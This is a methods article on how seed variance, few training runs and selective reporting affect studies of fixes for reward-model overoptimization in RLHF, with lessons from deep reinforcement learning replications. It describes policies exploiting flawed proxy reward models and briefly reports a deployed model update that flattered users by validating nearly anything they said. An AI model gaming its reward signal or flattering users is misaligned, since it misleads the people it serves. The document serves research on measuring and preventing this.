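# Seed variance, statistical power and selective reporting in studies of RLHF overoptimization fixes

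## How a fix for overoptimization is tested, and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training hard against it eventually yields responses with higher scores but lower quality. Researchers call this overoptimization and have proposed many fixes. To test a fix, they usually train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two. Both training runs involve random choices, so repeating the comparison may give a different result, and most papers repeat it only a few times.

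### The three stages

RLHF begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), laid out a pipeline with three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun, still describes this pipeline as typical.

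RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which labelers write good responses to prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT) and the model learns to imitate them. Then labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from the rankings. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the policy.

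The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer removed. A small new layer, the head, takes that layer's place and turns the network's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into one number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which people chose $y_c$ over $y_r$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

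The function $\sigma$ converts a lead in score into a predicted probability of winning the comparison. A lead of 0 gives 50 percent and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

Policy training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

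where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages the log of how much more probable the policy makes them than the starting model did. The number $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. InstructGPT's developers added this penalty specifically to reduce overoptimization, which makes it the oldest of the fixes discussed here and the one that newer fixes have to beat.

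### Measuring overoptimization without people

Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that in overoptimization, the policy's score from the reward model improves, even on prompts held out from training, but the score no longer tracks what people want. This is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a reward model does well on its training comparisons and badly on new ones. Lambert's example from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model validated nearly anything a user told it. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards, while the offline benchmarks looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

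Studying overoptimization systematically requires measuring a policy's true quality at many points during training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and in many cases fell.

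They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all: draw $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses costs about 5.9. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

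$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much real quality improves with each early step away from the start, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each curve has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance one can go before real quality falls and the gain at that point. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$.

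The best-of-n curve passed a fair test. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite, which cannot be right. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Replacing people with a gold reward model leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation. They add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over. Researchers still use the setup. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the best achievable gold score grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.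 Collecting more preference data therefore improves the score slowly, which is one reason to look for other fixes.

### What a mitigation experiment looks like

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. For the baseline, they trained one proxy reward model and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against it. For the fix, they trained five proxies on the same data and combined the five scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in one version of the experiment they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

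The main result of such an experiment is a plot of gold score against KL divergence, with one curve per recipe. Overoptimization makes a curve turn down, and a successful fix prevents that downturn. Coste and colleagues also report each recipe's gold score at the end of training and compare final policies by win rate, the share of prompts on which one policy's response beats the other's. With best-of-n sampling and noisy labels, the fix raised the final gold score by up to about 75 percent over the average for single reward models.

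A table of final scores can make a fix look effective when the curve would show that it only slowed the policy down. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from the initial policy, not on the penalty. In their setup the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. A recipe that merely slows the policy down can therefore end with a better score than a baseline that trained past its peak, without making the reward model any harder to exploit.

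### Where chance enters

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The generator produces the same sequence of "random" choices whenever it starts from the same seed, and a different sequence if the seed changes. A *run* is one complete execution of a training stage. Chance affects every stage, so changing the seed of one stage changes only some of the random choices.

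**Pretraining.** The pretrained model is one of many that the same process could have produced. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that Sellam and colleagues repeated the pretraining of BERT, an early language model, and got significantly different results on later tasks. Repeating pretraining is too expensive for RLHF studies. Coste and colleagues start every policy from the same pretrained model, so its peculiarities affect both the baseline and the fix, and rerunning the later stages won't reveal them.

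Chance enters through the preference data. The prompts are sampled, a model samples the responses, and labelers do not fully agree on which response is better, so a second dataset collected the same way would differ. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which did not cover RLHF, found that resampling the training data caused more variance in results than any other source of chance in the learning procedure. The starting values of the network's weights generally contributed less than half as much.

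A reward model's new head has no pretrained weights, so it starts from random ones. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an early OpenAI result on summarization, draws them from a normal distribution. The order of the training comparisons is also random. One seed usually controls both the initial weights and the data order, and the five reward models in the ensemble of Coste and colleagues differ only in these two things. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), a study of text classifiers, gave each its own seed and trained a model with every combination of the seeds.

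In policy training, the seed sets the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples. The sampled responses matter in a way that data order in ordinary supervised training does not, because the policy learns from its own output. A lucky response early on changes the policy, which then samples different responses, and the next update builds on those. Runs of the same recipe can therefore end far apart. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning outside RLHF, an estimated effect changed sign across three seeds.

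**Hardware arithmetic.** Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the split depends on the type of processor, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that it also depends on how many requests the machine handles together. The resulting differences are tiny, but one can change which word the model chooses, and the rest of the response can then differ too.

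The effect on test scores can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points across batch sizes for one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on a short mathematics contest, and 1.4 points for the same model on a longer test. In policy training, the same discrepancies can change the responses the policy learns from, so two runs with identical seeds may produce different policies.

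**The test.** Finally, the finished policy responds to a limited set of prompts, usually by sampling, and a judge scores or compares the responses. A gold reward model applies one fixed standard, but human judges often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, as their judge. Scores also vary when the same model is tested repeatedly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a standard deviation across such tests of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and 0.22 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

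Lambert separates this evaluation noise from variation in training because more testing of a finished model reduces evaluation noise but can't show what a second training run would have produced.

### Reading a gap between two recipes

To see how the effect of chance is measured, suppose a team trains a baseline recipe with five different seeds, and the policies win 47, 49, 50, 51 and 53 percent of comparisons against a fixed reference model. The mean is 50 percent. The *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a single run from the mean, is 2.2 points. The *standard error* estimates how far the average of five runs typically falls from the average of infinitely many. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is 1 point here.

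The standard deviation has to come from separate runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or between test prompts instead, because neither shows how a new run would turn out.

The team then adds its fix, trains five more times and gets 50, 52, 53, 54 and 56. The mean is 53, a gain of 3 points, and the standard error of that gain is about 1.4. To test whether the gain is *significant*, the team calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the two recipes were equally good. A standard t-test gives about 7 percent. Researchers conventionally require less than 5 percent, so the gain is not significant, although the fix may well work.

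*Power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect. If the true gain is 3 points and runs vary as much as they do in this example, a study with five runs per recipe will reach significance a little less than half the time.

Many comparisons use fewer runs than that. If the team had trained each recipe once, it would have seen one of the 25 possible pairings of these results. The fix scores higher in 20 of them, ties in 2 and scores lower in 3, with apparent gains ranging from −3 to +9 points. In a comparison of single runs, a fix with no effect would still beat the baseline half the time, and if scores follow a bell curve with this spread, it would lead by 3 points or more about one time in six.

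*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a problem its researchers found in their own fine-tuning experiments. They had been concluding that recipe B was worse than recipe A from one score each, which assumes that a second run of A would return the same score. The paper compares this to using an unchecked ruler, since one should measure the same object twice before declaring that two objects differ in length. Likewise, when one run of a fix beats one run of a baseline, the meaning of the lead depends on how large it is compared with the scatter between runs, which a single pair of runs doesn't show.

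## The case that a few runs are enough

Researchers who study overoptimization know that runs vary, but many still train each recipe only once or three times, for several reasons. A large effect shows up in almost any run. When a fix works with small and large reward models, and with little data and a lot, those experiments already serve as replications of one another. A curve that covers a whole training run holds more information than a final score. Every extra seed also uses compute that could go to a larger model or a new setting. The ensemble study by Coste and colleagues is a good test of this reasoning because it covers many settings, reports large gains and discloses its number of seeds.

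### The ensemble experiment

Coste and colleagues built their proxy reward models from Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The full training set had 46,000 prompts with two responses each, and the trained proxies agreed with 60 to 75 percent of held-out labels. For an ensemble of $k = 5$ proxies trained with different seeds, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the study compared three ways of turning the scores into one reward:

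$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{UWO}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i - r_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The last is uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), which subtracts the variance among the proxies, times a chosen weight $\lambda$, from their mean score. Suppose four proxies give a response a score of 1 and the fifth, which has an exploitable flaw, gives it 6. The mean is 2, the worst case is 1, and UWO with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0. A second response that scores 1.5 with all five proxies gets 1.5 under every rule, so it ranks below the first response under averaging but above it under the worst-case rule and UWO.

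The researchers ran best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, a KL divergence of about 8.4. All three rules improved the final gold score over the single-reward-model average, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the averaging rule still led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules did not.

They also trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 removed the rest. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably.

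The main PPO plot averages three PPO seeds, with each method at its best KL penalty. The other PPO plots use one seed, "due to the low variance observed". Baseline results average over the five proxy reward models, each used alone. This is sensible because the fix uses the same five models, so a bad batch would hurt both. But the PPO seeds change only the last stage of training. All three policies trained with a given rule are trained against the same five models, so the low variance doesn't show how much results would vary if the ensemble were rebuilt.

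### Large effects

Reruns of other kinds of training support the claim that large effects need few runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, to improve a model's descriptions of its own internal states. Over five seeds, the gain in one quality score averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Outside RLHF, *MLToolBench* (2026) compared two ways of training agents to do machine learning work, with three seeds each. One led by 20.8 percentage points on familiar kinds of tasks and by 5.0 on unfamiliar ones, and its worst run beat the other's best on both. With three runs each, a given one of two equally good methods would beat the other this completely one time in 20, so the size of the 20.8-point gap is more persuasive than the ordering.

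*QLPO* (2026) shows a large and a small effect in the same runs. It modifies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm so that reasoning models write shorter answers, and reports three seeds for each of two models.

| Comparison | Change | Standard deviation between runs | Change ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench*, success on familiar tasks | +20.8 points | 1.0 (baseline only) | 21 |
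| *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, description quality | +0.089 | 0.010 (of the gain) | 8.9 |
| *QLPO*, answer length, 3B model | −1,024 tokens | 216 | 4.7 |
| *QLPO*, answer length, 7B model | −2,503 tokens | 961 | 2.6 |
| *QLPO*, accuracy, 7B model | +0.3 points | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| *QLPO*, accuracy, 3B model | +0.4 points | 0.65 | 0.6 |

With three runs per recipe, the standard error of a gain is about 0.8 standard deviations. The 3B model's cut in length is almost six standard errors, so three runs are enough to establish it. Its gain in accuracy is less than one standard error.

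However, researchers can't call an effect large without knowing how much results vary between seeds. The 5-point gain on unfamiliar tasks would mean little in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where three seeds of one supervised fine-tuning recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model differed by 7.7 points in accuracy. That difference was larger than the effect of any change to data or recipe that its researchers tried. Variance also depends on the measure. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of responses with no final answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Low variance on one measure in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a single seed is enough elsewhere.

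The 75 percent improvement from ensembles is hard to interpret because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary, and moving it changes every percentage. Win rates don't depend on that zero. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the best-of-n responses chosen by ensembles beat those chosen by single reward models on about 58 percent of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure was 72 to 74 percent for averaging and UWO. These are solid gains, though 58 percent sounds much more modest than 75 percent better.

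### Agreement across settings

Coste and colleagues varied the size of the reward models, the amount of data, the KL penalty, $\lambda$ and the number of proxies in the ensemble. They also tried 35 percent label noise and extended PPO to 10,000 steps. At every KL penalty, the cautious rules matched or beat the average single reward model. If the fix did nothing, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and ten wins in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries. Varying the setup can also show whether the fix works with a larger reward model, which twenty runs with one small reward model can't.

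The coin-toss calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but many of them are not. Changing the KL penalty, $\lambda$ or the number of PPO steps doesn't require new reward models. If one ensemble of five reward models happens to be unusually robust, the fix will look good at every penalty. Suppose half the variance in the measured gain comes from the reward models and half from PPO. Then testing twelve penalties on one ensemble gives a slightly less precise estimate of the gain than two fully independent runs would.

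The seed of a reward model can matter a great deal. Coste and colleagues separately plotted single reward models that had the same data and settings but different seeds. The model with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did, so validation loss, the usual check on a reward model's quality, did not predict which ones would fail.

Changing the reward model's size, its training data or the label noise requires new reward models, so agreement across those settings is stronger evidence. But the settings still share a gold model, a source of prompts and a family of pretrained models. The shared family matters because earlier experiments found ensembles more robust when their members came from different pretraining seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes these experiments and reports that even then all members shared some failures.

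A reproduction by another team removes more of these links. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) replicated the ensemble finding with five independent runs, two tasks, responses from three language models and several levels of label noise. Their reward models were small networks or decision trees that took as input an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. They averaged ten such models, so their result supports ensembles in general more than the cautious rules.

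Testing a method across several settings also can't show why its results differ between them. Under PPO, averaging five proxies beat single reward models on 51 percent of prompts with the 7-million-parameter proxies and 56 percent with the 1.3-billion-parameter ones. Averaging may work better with larger reward models, or the difference may be due to chance. Without repeated ensembles at each size, we can't tell which.

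### Whole curves

Gao and colleagues provide the best example of what curves can offer. Their best-of-n formula held far beyond the data they had used to choose it. Their fits for different reward models also support one another. In the reinforcement learning formula, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size of reward model, and $\beta$ changed smoothly with size. Each size required its own training run. If seeds had large effects on $\beta$, the points would scatter around the trend, so a smooth trend is evidence of low variance, even with one run per size. (They left out two even smaller reward models, which were off the trend and barely better than chance.) The coefficients varied less smoothly with the amount of training data.

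This reasoning applies to separate curves, but not to the points along one curve. A PPO policy at step 2,000 was trained from the policy at step 1,900, so a hundred points on the curve still come from one run. The points on a best-of-n curve are also related. To save compute, Coste and colleagues generated one pool of responses per prompt, sorted it by proxy score and used the ranking to calculate the average score of the top-ranked response in any smaller sample. Every point on the curve uses the same pool and ranking. At $n = 12{,}500$, the estimate rests on the single top-ranked response to each of 1,000 prompts.

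A curve is most useful for showing that a fix has removed the collapse in gold score. The collapse is distinctive, and researchers have seen it many times. Coste and colleagues reproduced it, averaging five seeds for best-of-n and three runs for PPO. If single reward models escaped the collapse one time in five, one flat curve from one ensemble would be weak evidence that the ensemble helped. But if ensembles were no better than single models, three separately trained ensembles would all produce flat curves only once in 125 tries. A few runs can therefore settle whether a fix removes the collapse, provided that each run has its own reward models.

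### The cost of another run

Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Sun and colleagues say that a smaller best-of-500 evaluation, covering three language models and two datasets, takes more than 100 hours on an older processor, and they stress that this is the time for a single trial.

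Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, argue most directly that repeated training runs take too much compute. They proposed QRPO, a method for training a policy directly on reward scores, and compared it with three alternatives. They list sources of randomness that could affect training, including data order and hardware arithmetic, but write that it is "computationally prohibitive to repeat the training several times for each setup". Their error bars come from sampling each trained model's responses three times. On one chat dataset, QRPO leads the next method by 0.0030 in length-adjusted reward. That is much larger than the error bars of 0.0003 to 0.0004, but the bars don't include any variation from training.

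They had enough compute to repeat the setups behind their headline results, though not every setup. They trained 225 models for each of the four methods, 900 in all, to give every method an equally thorough search for good settings. A fair search matters, because an untuned baseline can mislead readers more than an unlucky seed can. But the search ended with only 20 chosen setups, one for each method on each of five combinations of model and dataset. Training each of these four more times would have added 80 runs, or about 9 percent.

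Another best-of-n replication would also need less compute than the 700 hours suggest. The responses come from the starting policy, so a second ensemble could rank the same responses, which already have gold scores. The only new work would be training five more proxies and running them on those responses. Coste and colleagues recommend ensembles partly because fine-tuning extra reward models is "relatively inexpensive", and the same reasoning applies to a second ensemble. The reward models of Sun and colleagues need even less compute. One type trains in 8 seconds on a CPU, compared with 79 minutes on a GPU for a 2-billion-parameter language model, although the language model was more accurate on helpfulness. PPO replications can't reuse responses and their gold scores because each new run generates its own responses.

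Some evidence suggests that larger models vary less between seeds, which would make scale a partial substitute for more seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models on programming problems with automatic tests as the reward, ran three seeds at each of two sizes. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and under 0.5 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and the recipes ranked in the same order in every seed at both sizes. However, the 7.7-point spread in a different kind of training occurred at 35 billion parameters, so larger models can't be counted on to vary less.

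### Telling one fix from another

The argument for few runs is weakest when comparing two fixes. In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, averaging beat single reward models on 57.8 percent of prompts, the worst-case rule on 58.3 percent and UWO on 58.2 percent. Coste and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point, but these measure how the result varies with the choice of single reward model to compare against. They don't include the variation from building a new ensemble, which could easily reverse the order.

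The PPO results separate the rules more clearly. UWO won 59.0 percent with the smallest proxies and 63.1 percent with the largest, compared with 50.8 and 56.2 percent for averaging. These gaps of 8 and 7 points came from two separately trained ensembles and were in the same direction, which the formulas give a reason to expect. That is decent evidence that caution helps under PPO. The two cautious rules differed by 1.1 points with the smallest proxies, with standard deviations of 3.7. A better basis for choosing between them is that the worst-case rule has no $\lambda$ to tune.

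## The case that small gains from few runs cannot be trusted: lessons from deep reinforcement learning

A gap of one point between two fixes, like the one between the two cautious ensemble rules, could easily reverse if someone retrained the models. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning have studied this problem since at least 2017. They train neural networks, usually from scratch, to play video games or control simulated robots, and PPO comes from their field. Some of them reran published experiments many times and found that several accepted rankings were uncertain or wrong. On this view, RLHF has the same problem, but its researchers haven't measured it as carefully.

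### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run. They trained it ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, keeping the settings identical and changing only the seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Anyone who saw only the average curves would have concluded that they came from two algorithms, one much better than the other.

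The p-value itself is hard to defend. The paper describes it as coming from an average t-test "across entire training distribution", so the test used scores from throughout training, but extra scores from the same runs don't amount to extra runs. The t-statistic and p-value also don't match as results of a single test. If the test compared five final scores with five others, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

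The split matters too, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. On average, about six of those splits will be significant in a t-test at the 5 percent level, even though every run used the same algorithm. One can also test a split without assuming a normal distribution, by counting how many of the 126 splits produce a gap at least as large. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/126, or about 0.008. The experiment shows that two averages of five runs can differ widely, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

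Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers tested only final scores, which is the right comparison. On a walking robot, one algorithm scored 44 percent higher than another over five runs each. The p-value was 0.33, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −81 to +112 percent.

More seeds would not have fixed every problem they found. They ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO, replacing a policy network of two 64-unit layers with one that had layers of 400 and 300 units lowered the average from 2,201 to −1,180. A new method can therefore show a large gain because its developers chose a weak implementation of the baseline, and that gain will reappear with every seed. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update raised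 three methods' scores on one task from between 25 and 34 points to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth method.

Henderson and colleagues also complained that some researchers trained many times and reported only the top few runs. This favors methods with more variable results, since the best of ten runs is further above the average when the runs are more spread out.

### How many runs would have been enough

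In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two copies of the same code for DDPG, a robot-control algorithm, which they first presented as different algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2". They ran each copy on HalfCheetah with five seeds and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.

A test at the 5 percent level should make this mistake one time in 20, so one example proves little. They then measured the error rate by drawing pairs of groups at random from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false alarm slightly more than 5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, did so about 10 percent of the time.

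Missing a real improvement was a bigger risk. In a pilot study with five runs per algorithm, a modified DDPG scored 4,905 against 3,523 for the standard version, a 39 percent gain that was not statistically significant. Colas and colleagues calculated that if the true gap were that large, a study with five runs each would miss it 51 percent of the time, and one with ten runs each 19 percent of the time. These figures assume a one-sided test, which looks only for a gain in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test would miss it roughly two thirds of the time with five runs and just under one third of the time with ten. The researchers then ran ten seeds per algorithm and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

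Planning such a study requires an estimate of the spread between runs, and a small pilot gives a poor one. In one of their calculations, a study needed 17 runs per algorithm. With a five-run pilot that underestimated the standard deviation by 40 percent, which isn't unusual, the same calculation would have given 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, then more runs than the calculation gives, and a significance threshold stricter than 5 percent.

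*CRAX* found the same problem after training every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The typical margin of error fell from about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. But on two of the tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who stopped at three seeds would have had no reason to doubt that the result was precise.

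Few runs can still be enough to detect a large effect. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents with and without memory in small grid worlds, estimates that detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points takes 3 seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. Evaluating each trained agent three more times would only reduce the 43 seeds to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

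### A hundred runs of every Atari game

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran the largest of these checks. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm gets the equivalent of two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most papers using it had reported three or five runs per game. The team trained five published algorithms, plus a variant of one, 100 times on every game, which took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with three or five runs might have reported.

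Researchers usually summarized results by averaging the runs on each game and taking the median across games. With few runs, this median was so unstable that a reasonably precise estimate took 50 to 100 runs per game. It was also biased when runs were few. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over the next-best algorithm.

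The researchers also reanalyzed existing runs from three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Published claim | What the reanalysis found |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | OTR beats DER | DER may be better |
| Atari 100k | CURL beats DER | DER is better when both are scored the same way |
| Atari, full-length training | M-IQN beats Rainbow | The intervals overlap heavily |
| Atari, full-length training | C51 is much better than DQN | The intervals overlap heavily once DQN uses a newer optimizer |
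| Procgen, 16 generated games | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | A 40 to 50 percent chance of scoring higher |
| DeepMind Control, 6 robot tasks | Each new algorithm beats earlier ones | Most don't consistently rank above those they claimed to beat |

The CURL result is explained by a difference in scoring, not by seeds. CURL evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score, but compared it with an ordinary final score for DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER scored far higher than CURL.

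Even when intervals overlap, the original claim may still be right, because a small study can miss a real improvement as easily as it can report a false one. SPR's lead over DER, for example, was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more.

### Summaries for a handful of runs

Because 100 runs are impractical for most laboratories, Agarwal and colleagues recommended statistics that work better with three to ten runs. The example below uses invented scores for a new method and a baseline, with four runs on each of two games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches an average human.

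| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Baseline | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The *interquartile mean* pools all the scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the new method, the middle four of the eight scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.65. The new method leads by 0.375 on the ordinary mean, almost entirely because of the single score of 3.9, but by only 0.025 on the interquartile mean.

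A *stratified bootstrap* then puts an interval around the result. It draws four scores at random from each game's four, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. One draw for the new method might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 on the first game and 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 3.9 on the second, which gives an interquartile mean of 0.60. After thousands of draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the recomputed values. To get an interval for the lead, the bootstrap redraws both methods' scores each time and subtracts one statistic from the other.

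The *probability of improvement* compares every run of one method with every run of the other on the same game, counting a win as 1 and a tie as ½:

$$P(\text{new beats old}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M} \frac{W_g + \tfrac{1}{2}T_g}{n_{\text{new}}\, n_{\text{old}}},$$

where $M$ is the number of games, $W_g$ and $T_g$ are the new method's wins and ties on game $g$, and $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of runs per game. The new method gets 10.5 out of 16 on the first game and 7.5 out of 16 on the second, or 66 and 47 percent. The average is 56 percent, only slightly better than a coin toss. This number ignores the size of each win, so a method that is reliably 1 percent better scores as high as one that is reliably twice as good.

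These tools are less suitable for RLHF, partly because the bootstrap works with few runs per game only by pooling 26 games. An RLHF study with one set of prompts and one gold reward model has nothing similar to pool. In the Atari data, the bootstrap's intervals for overall scores were about right with 5 to 10 runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs.

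The interquartile mean also discards the worst quarter of runs. Suppose a baseline's gold score collapses in one run out of five, and a fix prevents the collapse. The interquartile mean would discard that run and so would not show the improvement the fix was designed to produce. For overoptimization, it would be better to show every run, or at least report the share that collapse.

### Did practice improve?

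Reporting improved more than the number of runs did. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on teams of agents that learn to cooperate. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty, though more reported standard deviations in later years, especially 2021. The reviewers also showed that the choice of tasks can change the result of a comparison. An algorithm called QMIX clearly beat one called VDN on 14 StarCraft maps, but the difference disappeared on a plausible selection of six of those maps.

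In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) counted runs in papers from a major 2022 conference. Of the 18 papers that used HalfCheetah or other tasks from the same robot simulator, 11 had three to five runs and only 3 had more than ten. They proposed training each algorithm five times, testing for a difference, and adding five more runs if the result is still unclear. Planning these repeated tests in advance keeps the overall error rate under control. In their trials, five runs each were enough to separate PPO from a newer algorithm, SAC, on HalfCheetah, but 30 runs each were not enough on a task with a one-legged hopping robot.

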